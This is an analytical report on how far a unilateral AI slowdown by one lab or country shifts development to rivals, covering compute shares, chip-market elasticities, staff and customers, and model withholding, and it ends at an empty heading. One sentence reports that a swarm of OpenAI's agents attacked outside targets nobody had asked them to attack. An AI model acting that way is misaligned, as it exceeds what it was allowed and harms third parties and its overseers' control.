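# Estimating how far a unilateral AI slowdown shifts development to other actors

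## Why a slowdown by one developer may not slow AI

A unilateral AI slowdown is a decision by one company or country to build more capable AI systems more slowly than it could, with no guarantee that its rivals will do the same. The usual reason is safety, because researchers get more time to study existing systems before stronger ones are built. The usual doubt is that someone else will build the stronger systems anyway. Leakage is the share of the slowdown that other actors undo. A value of 0 means they undo none of it, 1 means they undo all of it, and a negative value means they slow down too.

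In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that urged the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that the signatories thought no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, publicly supported a slower pace. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. By the end of November Anthropic had taken a small step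 alone, delaying one large training run by six weeks.

In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone does better if all hold back, but each party does better for itself by carrying on, whatever the others do. Describing AI development this way assumes that leakage is high, so that a lab that slows alone makes the full sacrifice and gains very little safety. If leakage were low, a lab or a country could get much of the benefit alone, and the question would be whether that benefit justified the sacrifice.

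### The developers and what they work with

The frontier is the highest AI capability that any developer has reached by a given date. A leader is a developer or country at the frontier, and a follower is one behind it. In late 2026 the leaders are the American companies Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google (through Google DeepMind). Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also build large models. Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Moonshot. In early 2025, just after DeepSeek startled the industry, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five US companies could make models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company had joined them.

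Because the leading developers are concentrated in the United States, the effect of a slowdown depends heavily on who slows. If one American firm slows, its nearest rivals are other American firms, which buy the same chips, hire from the same pool of engineers and sell to the same customers. If the US government slows all of them, the nearest rivals are in China, where developers are some months behind and short of chips.

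Compute is the industry's term for the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train, study and run AI models. Chips are the main part of it. Anthropic, in a policy paper on competition with China, called compute "the most important ingredient" for frontier models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the US has about nine times as much compute as China. The classic large-scale use of compute is pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns by predicting enormous quantities of text. The model is then trained further on narrower tasks. Developers also need compute for experiments and for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. A lab can shift much of its compute between these uses, so a lab that cuts back on research does not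 have to leave its chips idle.

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Some developers, including several Chinese ones, release open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can run, study and modify. Most leading American developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access. A rival can still buy access, collect a model's answers and train its own weaker model on them, which is called distillation.

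Distillation is part of why China trails by less than its shortage of chips would suggest. In Anthropic's account, summarised by The Decoder, Chinese labs stay close to the frontier through smuggled chips, access to US compute in foreign data centres, and copying from American models. Brookings gives more credit to engineering in China, where developers have relied heavily on mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of a model for each piece of text and so need less compute to run. The two accounts are compatible, but the balance between them matters for leakage, because a follower that relies on copying will run short of things to copy when the leader stops, whereas one that relies on its own engineering will keep going.

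### What can follow when one developer slows

Leakage happens most directly when resources move to other developers. Chips that the slowing developer does not buy go to another buyer. Engineers who want to do frontier work leave for a lab that still does it. Customers who want the best model buy it from a rival, which helps fund that rival's next model.

How much AI development shifts to other actors depends on the kind of slowdown. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposes that the government require AI companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. Under such a rule, companies would keep their chips and continue to earn money from them, so rivals would gain much less than if a lab shrank. American export controls also limit the shift to China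 by restricting sales of advanced chips there, so a chip that an American lab gives up is far more likely to end up with another American lab than with DeepSeek.

Rivals may also deliberately speed up or slow down in response. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* points to the temptation to speed up, since whoever continues while the others pause could inherit the lead. But a rival that was racing mainly out of fear of the leader now has less to fear, so it may slow down too. The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow an American slowdown because China also wants AI development to go safely.

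*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" among companies, in which good practice at one firm leads others to adopt it. Amodei's example is hiring. Anthropic asks recruits who came because of some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and Amodei writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. After the September essay, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind also quickly agreed to match Anthropic's promise to admit outside safety evaluators, according to The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), a critical commentary on the plan. But admitting evaluators slows a company down very little, and rivals may still decline to copy a precaution that would slow them more.

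In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, made the best-known appeal for a costly slowdown, a letter calling on all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, recounts that the letter drew tens of thousands of signatures but no lab paused, and attributes this to the fact that no lab could be confident the others would follow. That is plausible, but because no lab went first, the letter is weak evidence of how rivals would treat one that did.

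A slowdown can leak even if rivals don't react to it, because they can overtake the leader by continuing at their current pace. Suppose that a leader is six months ahead of a follower, that both advance at the same speed, and that the leader stops for a year. The follower draws level after six months and pushes the frontier forward for the remaining six. The leader loses a year of progress but the frontier loses only half a year, so half of the slowdown has leaked. By this route, a three-month pause would not leak, while a three-year pause would leak five-sixths and leave the former leader two and a half years behind. Leakage therefore depends on the length of the slowdown, even with identical rivals.

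The example assumes that the follower's speed does not depend on the leader. If followers learn from leaders, a slowdown also deprives them of a source of ideas. Suppose that half of the follower's progress came from the leader, through published research, distillation, theft or staff who changed jobs, and that this half stopped at once. The follower would then need twelve months to catch up instead of six, and none of the one-year pause would leak. In practice that half would not stop at once, because the follower could still copy the leader's existing models and has six months' worth of them to work through. The share of the pause that leaks should therefore be between none and half for such a pair, depending on how quickly the follower exhausts what the leader has already made.

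This last route is the hardest of the four to measure. *America First*, a newsletter essay about a model release by Moonshot, argues that if Chinese open models owe as much to American ones as one independent researcher's rough estimate suggests, coordinated pacing by US labs would probably slow open models elsewhere too. The essay calls this speculation.

### The competing claims

Anthropic writes that a single lab could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less than a joint pause. It would change which lab is the front-runner without starting the wider deliberation that is now missing. A slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Anthropic therefore wants several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others have stopped. It says it would expect to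 slow or pause on those terms.

Anthropic's argument that it should not stop alone invites some suspicion because, as Karpf noted in September, the company was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. But the argument does not depend on Anthropic's motives. Its second half raises the separate issue of how careful the developer that replaces Anthropic would be. A careless rival can produce the same frontier on the same date as a rival as careful as Anthropic, but with more danger.

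A related argument, which dates from the debate over the 2023 letter, is that a safety-conscious lab should save its lead until dangerous systems are close, when a month of safety research may be much more useful than it is today. A lab that slows down alone now would delay dangerous AI only slightly, and it would lose both its lead and the chance to slow down later. Less careful labs would then build the systems that matter most.

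The argument for saving the lead depends on the leader being more careful than its rivals and recognising when to use that lead. Neither is safe to assume. Felstead observes that every frontier lab might believe itself the careful one and so conclude that it should keep going. There is also no agreed sign that the right moment has come. Amodei thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of strong ones, but that today's models are very useful for studying those risks. Someone who accepts the case for saving the lead could take this as a sign that the time to use it has come.

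*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's claim that AI development in democracies can slow only by the amount of the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead, and Amodei thinks they would then be able to dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but objects that the word "lead" covers too many kinds of advantage. A country can be ahead on model benchmarks and behind in robotics or manufacturing, and a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other.

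In his second essay, Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable" but still asks for a slower pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes his answer to the worry about China as saying that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. By contrast, the Patriot Post quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as saying that a policy that slows American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at significant risk.

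The AI Futures Project disputes the assumption that each month of American slowdown shortens the American lead by a month. If American companies have weaker models, Chinese companies have less to distil from, and worse algorithms and models to steal. The group puts the present lead at roughly four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It adds that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance looked imminent. Parrack doubts that the lead in models is what the United States should protect. If China can distil American models, steal their weights or copy their algorithms, it could close much of that lead overnight. The American advantage in compute is harder to take away, and a slower pace would give American labs time to improve their security.

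Even the more hopeful of these estimates does not give very much extra time. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project's estimate of one year is at the bottom of that range, and it assumes a complete halt, which Amodei rejects. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He still wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. So low leakage can support the case for a one-sided pause, but an international agreement would still be needed.

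Most of these positions depend on quantities that their holders estimate roughly or don't state. Testing them requires first deciding what leakage measures, because a slowdown can change rivals' effort, the position of the frontier and the level of risk by different amounts. Each of the four routes then needs its own estimate, and the estimates have to be combined into one range for a firm and another for a country. The last step is to check whether the advice to slow down, or not to, would change anywhere within that range.

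## Choosing what to measure

The idea of leakage comes from climate economics. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), a United Nations panel's survey of climate research, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them. If the acting countries cut emissions by 100 million tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 15 million, leakage is 0.15.

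The IPCC describes two ways that restricting emissions in some countries can increase them in others. Restrictions can raise fuel prices at home, so production moves to places with weaker rules. They can also reduce world demand for fuel, which lowers its price and leads other countries to burn more. But many developing countries may lack the investment climate to take advantage. AI has a similar limit. A lab that gives up chips leaves more for others, but only developers with the money and electricity to run them can use the extra supply.

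Estimating how far AI development shifts to other actors requires separate measures of effort, progress at the frontier, and risk, because the effect of a thousand chips on AI progress depends on who has them. A developer at the frontier can use them to build something new, while a developer a year behind may use them to build something that already exists. A single ratio is enough for carbon because a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted.

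### Effort, progress and risk

Leakage in activity copies the carbon ratio:

*leakage in activity = rise in rivals' development effort ÷ cut in the restrained developer's effort*

Effort can be measured in chips, spending or research staff, as long as both halves of the ratio use the same unit. If a lab withdraws 10,000 chips from research and its rivals add 4,000, leakage in activity is 0.4. If the rivals instead withdraw 2,000 of their own, leakage is −0.2.

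Leakage in frontier progress is the share of the frontier's normal advance that happens anyway. For a complete pause:

*leakage in frontier progress = frontier's advance during the pause ÷ advance it would have made without the pause*

A value of 0 means the frontier stood still, and 1 means it moved as usual. The value can exceed 1 if rivals speed up enough to carry the frontier further than it would otherwise have gone. It cannot fall below 0 during a complete pause, because the frontier does not move backwards.

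A developer that slows down only partly still makes some of its usual advance, which is not leakage. The estimator should subtract this remaining advance from both the numerator and the denominator of the leakage ratio. Suppose the frontier would normally advance by 10 units, the slowed leader would advance it by 5 alone, and the total with rivals is 7. Rivals have then replaced 2 of the 5 missing units, so leakage is 0.4.

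Leakage in risk compares the one-sided slowdown with a common rule, meaning the same limit applied to every developer in question:

*leakage in risk = 1 − (risk reduction from the one-sided slowdown ÷ risk reduction from the common rule)*

If a common rule would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 8 percentage points and the one-sided slowdown lowers it by 2, leakage in risk is 0.75. If the one-sided slowdown instead raises the chance by 2 points, leakage is 1.25 and the policy has backfired. Leakage will be lower if rivals slow down too, but it is negative only if the one-sided slowdown cuts risk by more than the common rule would.

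Leakage in risk is measured against a common rule, so it can be high even when rivals do nothing new. Suppose three identical labs each create a third of the danger. If one stops and the others carry on as before, the danger falls by a third. A common rule that stopped all three would remove all of the danger, so leakage in risk is two-thirds.

Leakage in risk can be high even when rivals slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs, one of which almost stops its capability research. The other two respond by cutting theirs from 50% to 35% of their compute, so leakage in activity is about −0.6. Yet the industry gets only 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring, which puts leakage in risk at 0.73. Someone who saw only the 0.73 might wrongly conclude that the rivals had taken over the research.

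### A six-week pause with a rival four weeks behind

Anthropic recently delayed a pretraining run for at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A simplified version of the case shows how far the three measures can diverge.

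Suppose the leader stops all development for six weeks, its nearest rival is four weeks behind and moves at the same speed, and nobody reacts. Leakage in activity is 0 because no rival takes on extra work. The rival spends the first four weeks catching up to the leader, during which the frontier does not move, and the last two weeks advancing it. The frontier therefore makes two weeks of progress instead of the usual six, so leakage in frontier progress is one-third.

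When both developers move at the same speed, leakage in frontier progress is 1 − (lead ÷ pause) if the pause is longer than the lead, and 0 otherwise.

Now suppose the lab that pauses is not the leader. The leader carries on and the frontier makes its full six weeks of progress, so leakage in frontier progress is 1, while leakage in activity is still 0. The value of 1 means only that the frontier did not depend on the paused lab.

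The risk figures in this example are invented. Suppose that all the danger comes from frontier systems, and that each week of delay at the frontier lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. A common rule that stopped everyone for six weeks would lower that chance by 0.6 points. The one-sided pause delays the frontier by only four weeks and lowers the chance by 0.4 points, so leakage in risk is also one-third. But if the rival is less careful than the leader, its taking the lead might add back 0.3 points. The pause would then lower the chance by only 0.1 points, and leakage in risk would be five-sixths.

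| Six-week pause, no reaction from rivals | Activity | Frontier progress | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses; equally careful rival is four weeks behind | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Leader pauses; less careful rival is four weeks behind | 0 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| A follower pauses; the leader carries on | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### What an estimate has to state

An estimate of leakage is hard to interpret unless it specifies who is slowing down, because work that moves between American labs counts as leakage in an estimate for one firm but not in one for the United States. Suppose that one American lab cuts its research by 10 units, another American lab adds 4 and a Chinese lab adds 1. Leakage in activity is 0.5 for the first lab. If a law instead made both American labs cut 10 units each, and the Chinese lab still added 1, leakage for the country would be 0.05.

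The restrained party can also be a coalition. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) opposes the idea that safety-minded companies must stop alone whatever their rivals do. If no global pause is possible, he would have the leading companies that take alignment (making AI do what its developers intend) seriously pause together for as long as their joint lead over the most advanced company that does not. By the rule above, such a pause leaks no frontier progress if the outsider keeps developing at the same speed. One member pausing alone for the same time could leak a great deal, because its nearest rival might be another member only a few weeks behind.

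The estimate also needs to specify what the developer cuts. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) distinguishes a halt to frontier training runs from one that also stops small-scale research into new capabilities. Anthropic's delay was the narrower kind, although a commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that the company also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. A lab could also hold back only the release of its models. The lab's internal progress would then continue as before, so rivals would have no lost progress to replace, though they could still gain customers.

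The right unit of effort also depends on what the developer cuts. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a lab that reduces capabilities research from 64% to 19% of its compute and increases the share spent on serving customers from 19% to 51%. This cuts its compute for capabilities research by 70% but leaves its total chips unchanged, so calculating leakage in activity from total chips would require dividing by zero. They estimate that a 15% cap on this research from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" (the rapid growth in capability once AI does the work of improving AI) by about a year.

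The estimator then needs a baseline for what everyone would have done without the slowdown. AI developers constantly add compute, so simply comparing compute before and after will exaggerate leakage. Suppose a rival's research compute grows from 100 units to 110 during a pause, but would have grown to 108 anyway. Only 2 of the 10 extra units are a response to the pause. If the restrained lab cut 20 units, leakage in activity is 2/20, or 0.1, whereas the before-and-after comparison would give 0.5.

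The baseline must also include what rivals gain from the leader, since Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". An estimate that assumes rivals would keep their old speed without that help will overstate how far the frontier moves.

Finally, the estimate needs a date or a level of capability at which to measure leakage. In the six-week example, the former leader ends the pause two weeks behind its rival. If both then move at the old speed, the rival stays in front and every later milestone arrives four weeks late instead of six, so leakage is one-third whenever it is measured. But if the former leader returns at twice its old speed, because it kept adding chips during the pause, it draws level two weeks after restarting and leads from then on. The rival makes no difference to when milestones beyond that point arrive, so leakage falls from one-third at the end of the pause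 to 0 at those milestones.

A simulation in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows the same reversal on a larger scale. A leading country and a follower six months behind are both trying to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and would reach the goal in 18 months without a pause. If it pauses at the start for 36 months, the follower overtakes it after 12 months. The follower then has nobody ahead to learn from, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date. By the end of the pause, according to the model's equations, the follower is about as far beyond the leader's starting point as the leader would normally get in ten months. Leakage in frontier progress at that date is therefore ten months out of 36, or about 0.28.

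The leader then restarts, overtakes the follower within two months and reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. The follower has not brought that date forward, so leakage measured at the milestone is 0. The inputs are illustrative, not estimates of real countries. Both measurements could be useful. The one at the milestone matters more if the main danger is the first system to surpass human scientists, while the one at the end of the pause matters more if a rival could do serious damage with a temporary lead.

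The estimate also depends on the unit of progress. In the same model, progress accelerates, so an unpaused leader takes 15 of its 18 months to cover the first half of the capability scale. A rival that took the frontier to the halfway point would have replaced half of the advance if measured on that scale, but five-sixths of it if measured in months of normal progress. Months are usually more convenient because they can be compared directly with the length of a pause.

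Anyone estimating leakage in risk must also say when the danger ends. Gan finds that a 24-month pause by both countries leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe if the danger ends once the first country reaches the final milestone. The chance is 79% if each country's systems stay dangerous until that country reaches the milestone itself.

### Catching up is not full leakage

A rival that catches up during a pause has only reached the point where the leader stopped, so catching up does not by itself make the pause useless, as people often argue. In the six-week example, the rival has caught up completely by the end of the fourth week, and the frontier has not moved. Full leakage in frontier progress would require a rival that was already level with the leader when the pause began, or one that sped up a great deal. A very long pause comes close to full leakage, but even a year-long pause would leave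 the frontier four weeks behind where it would have been.

The leader could also restart before a rival passes it. Irving defends conditional pauses, in which a lab moves its staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause. In the example, a leader that resumed after four weeks would have delayed the frontier by four weeks with no leakage in frontier progress.

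A leading developer that stops until its rivals catch up would still lose its whole lead, which is largely what worries Alexander about companies that stop while the race continues. Measuring leakage in frontier progress misses that loss completely, but measuring leakage in risk can capture it if the risk estimate includes how careful each developer is and what the leader could have done with its lead later.

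### Small delays with causes inside the lab

A slowdown can also achieve little for reasons unrelated to rivals. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, a six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the lab's other research continues. He thinks the model slightly understates this delay. Rivals could undo only those two to three days, and a rival four weeks behind at the same speed would undo none of them. Comparing the delay with the full 42 days of the pause would therefore suggest about 94% leakage even if rivals had undone nothing.

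The same caution applies to Amodei's proposed waiting periods, during which a lab could not use a new frontier model to help build its successors. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence (ASI). They find that a 60-day wait for each new model would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. Both delays are far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, but Gould and Bostock attribute this to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker.

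The effect inside the lab also varies with the milestone. According to Lifland, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Comparing the lab's own delay on one milestone with the delay including rivals on the other would give a meaningless estimate of leakage.

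An analyst can avoid these errors by first working out how long the delay would be if the restrained developer had no rivals, and then how much rivals shorten it. Leakage at a given milestone is then 1 − (delay with rivals ÷ delay without rivals). In the six-week example with equal speeds, this gives 1 − (4 ÷ 6), or one-third, as before. In the simulation of two countries, the 36-month pause delays the final milestone by 21.6 months, from month 18 to month 39.6. The delay would be the same if the follower did not exist, so leakage at this milestone is zero. The delay is 14.4 months shorter than the pause because the leader's compute kept growing while it waited, so it finished much faster once it restarted.

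## How much chips, staff and customers can move to rivals

A developer that slows down may free up chips, engineers and customers for its rivals. How much development shifts to rivals this way depends on how much the slowdown frees up, what share of that rivals take, and how much faster they develop AI as a result.

### Who has the compute

The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five American developers in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

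| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

If Anthropic slowed down, its four American rivals would still have about 81% of the five companies' combined compute. The uncertainty intervals are wide enough that Google DeepMind could have had more compute than OpenAI or less than Anthropic.

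The table omits Chinese developers, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) does not yet cover. Its figures for Meta and DeepMind are the least certain, because outsiders can't see how the parent companies divide their chips between the AI lab and other uses. The figures are also a year old, and OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. They combine compute for research and training with compute for serving customers. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, so a lab's total is only a rough measure of how much research it can do.

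National shares depend on whether the estimator counts chips by location or by owner. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States as of May 2025, and less than 5% in the European Union. Epoch AI counts by owner and finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese firms' share at just over 5%.

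The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of the country's compute, and adding it would raise China's share to between 8% and 10%. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, but counting chips by owner assigns these to the foreign cloud companies.

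### Chips that change hands

If a lab keeps its chips and uses them to serve customers, as in Larsen and Dean's example, it frees none for its rivals. Those rivals may even lose some business, because the lab can now serve more people.

When a lab cancels chip orders or gives up rented chips, those chips become available to other labs, which want them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a deal in which Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from xAI (now SpaceXAI) for up to $15 billion a year. If Anthropic gave up this capacity, SpaceXAI could use it to train its own models or look for another tenant.

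A simple market model gives the share of cancelled orders that rivals buy. Suppose the cancellation lowers the price of chips by 1%. Rivals respond by buying *e*% more, where *e* is their elasticity of demand. If they make up a share *w* of the market, their extra purchases equal *e·w*% of it. Suppliers respond to the lower price by producing *s*% less, where *s* is the elasticity of supply. Either a rival buys each cancelled chip or nobody makes it, so the cancelled orders equal the sum of the two responses, and

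*share of cancelled orders that rivals buy = e·w ÷ (s + e·w)*

With *e* = 1, *w* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.5, the share is 0.8 ÷ 1.3, or 62%. If supply is fixed, *s* is 0 and the price falls until rivals buy 100%.

The supply of computing capacity is close to fixed during a pause of a few months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major data centre takes about 24 months to go from approval to running chips in the United States, and 42 months in Germany. Much of the capacity that will open during a short pause is therefore already under construction. A one-year delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its life, by their estimate, so an owner who loses a tenant has a strong reason to find another quickly. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% that year, which suggests that other tenants were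 waiting for capacity.

Over several years, suppliers could build fewer chips in response to cancelled orders, and the share of the cancelled chips that rivals buy would fall. A longer pause would therefore shift less development to rivals through the chip market, even though it gives followers more time to catch up.

The 0.8 in the example leaves out buyers of AI chips other than the frontier labs. Epoch AI's central guess is that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025. The five labs in the table had 38% of them, including 31% held by Anthropic's four rivals. The other 62% were used for things like choosing advertisements, running open-weight models and serving ordinary cloud customers. Those other buyers would also buy more chips if the price fell. If their elasticity is also 1, the calculation becomes 0.31 ÷ (0.5 + 0.31 + 0.62), and rivals buy 22% of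 the cancelled chips. With fixed supply, they buy 33%.

The right estimate for a single firm probably lies between the narrow and broad versions. OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the industry, so their share of new orders is larger than their share of existing chips. If a lab quadruples its compute while the world's triples, its share of the new chips is one and a half times its share of the existing ones. Some chips may also never reach an open market. Google rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it, so it could give any chips Anthropic stops renting to DeepMind.

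If all five American labs cut back together, the main remaining rivals would be Chinese. With a tenth of the market and the same elasticities, Chinese buyers would take about 9% of the cancelled chips, or 16% if supply were fixed. Export controls should make the real figure lower.

These shares are estimates of leakage in activity only if the lab makes its whole cut by giving up chips. For example, a lab might cut research by 100 units, 30 by cancelling chip orders and 70 by using chips to serve customers instead. Only the 30 units from cancelled orders become available to rivals. If rivals buy 62% of those, they gain about 19 units, and leakage is about 0.19. Leakage is lower if rivals use some of those chips to serve customers.

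### From chips to speed

Suppose one of the five labs has 20% of their combined compute and gives up half of its chips, or 10% of the combined total. If the other four buy 62% of those chips, they gain 6.2% of the total. They started with 80%, so their compute grows by about 8%.

An 8% increase in rivals' total compute would make them about 4% faster. This assumes that they divide the new chips between research and customers as they divided the old ones, so their research compute also grows by 8%. It also uses a common simplification, that progress rises with the square root of research compute (the square root of 1.08 is 1.04), because doubling the number of experiments does not double the number of useful discoveries. Over a year, rivals would gain about two weeks, or about five days if they bought only 22% of the freed chips.

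The square root is close to a formula in Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, which takes it from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

*rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45*

By this formula, 8% more research compute makes a rival 3.5% faster.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive a different rule in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure AI by its time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and the supply of compute for experiments limits how fast algorithms improve. The time horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth halves time horizon growth.

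Under that rule, a single 8% gain in compute moves a rival ahead once but doesn't make it permanently faster. For a rival whose compute quadruples every year, 8% is about 20 days of growth. Under the square-root rule, the rival would need almost a year and a half to gain the same 20 days. Both rules suggest that rivals would gain weeks rather than many months from the freed chips, as long as several rivals share them.

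The gain is larger if one strong rival takes all the chips. Getting half of Anthropic's compute would increase OpenAI's compute by about 34%, which would make OpenAI about 16% faster under the square-root rule.

### Staff and customers

A lab that slows down makes its capabilities researchers available to rivals if it dismisses them, but not if it reassigns them to safety work. Few new people can gain frontier experience in a few months, so other labs would probably hire most of the dismissed researchers who wanted to continue that work.

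In Greenblatt's formula, 8% more research labour makes a rival about 4.3% faster. If compute and labour both rise by 8%, the rival becomes 8% faster, because the two exponents add to one. A lab that closes and sends its engineers and chips to the same rivals would therefore speed them up about twice as much as a lab that gives up only its chips.

There is little evidence on how many researchers would leave a lab that slowed down. Epoch AI recounts that Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages in late 2025, when Meta was trying to catch up. Those offers show how much a rival will pay for researchers, but not how many would leave because their lab had slowed down. Some might prefer a cautious employer, as Amodei's account of Anthropic's recruits suggests. The number who leave could also matter less as AI does more of the research, because departing engineers can't take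 the lab's internal models with them. They can still take knowledge of how the lab works, which a count of departures doesn't measure.

The effect of customers moving to rivals depends on how many leave, how soon, and how much of their money the rivals spend on research. Demand can change quickly, as when Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. But much of that increase may have been new spending on AI, so it doesn't show how many customers left a rival.

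*China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing, offers more direct evidence of switching. On OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models went from a negligible share of the text processed to a majority in about eighteen months. However, OpenRouter's users can switch models very easily, and a company that has built its products around one model may take much longer. Cheap models also account for a larger share of text than of revenue, and a rival would fund its research from revenue.

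If a lab slows its research but keeps selling its best model, customers have little reason to leave at first. They are likely to leave once a rival offers something better, so a lab with a long lead may lose very few during a short pause. If a rival uses the revenue from its new customers to rent the chips that the slowed lab gave up, the estimate should count only the chips as a gain in research effort, because adding the revenue would count the same gain twice.

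### Whom a withheld release delays

A lab that only withholds a finished model delays the people who wanted to use it and can't find a substitute. Commey (2026) models this in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* for open-weight release of a dual-use system, meaning one useful for both attack and defence.

The model divides users into sophisticated adversaries (such as state agencies and organised criminals), opportunistic attackers with few resources, and a scattered population of defenders. Each sophisticated adversary or defender finds an adequate substitute after a random time, at an average rate λ per year. The chance of having found one by time *t* is

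*1 − e^(−λt)*

where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718, not an elasticity. In leakage terms, this is the share of the withheld access that substitutes have restored by that date.

Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits for a substitute of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of withholding, 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute. Releasing the model at the start would have given access to the remaining 39% and 50%. If the model is equally useful to both groups, defenders lose more from withholding it.

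In general, withholding a model gives adversaries an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. The lab may still be right to withhold it. Opportunistic attackers may have almost no substitutes, so withholding can stop nearly all the misuse they would have added, and a lab can't recall open weights once people have copied them. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

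The rates can also be used to calculate how much closing off a source of substitutes helps, because the rates of independent routes add. If adversaries can steal the model or use a competitor's, and each route has a rate of 0.475 a year, closing one doubles their average wait from 1.05 years to 2.1.

The weak point is the constant λ, which makes a substitute as likely to appear in the first month as in any later month. A competitor six months behind will probably have nothing suitable in the first month and quite possibly something in the seventh. Its release would also reach many users at once, whereas in the model each group finds substitutes independently. The rates are illustrative, so the percentages are not forecasts for any real AI model.

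### If algorithms matter more than chips

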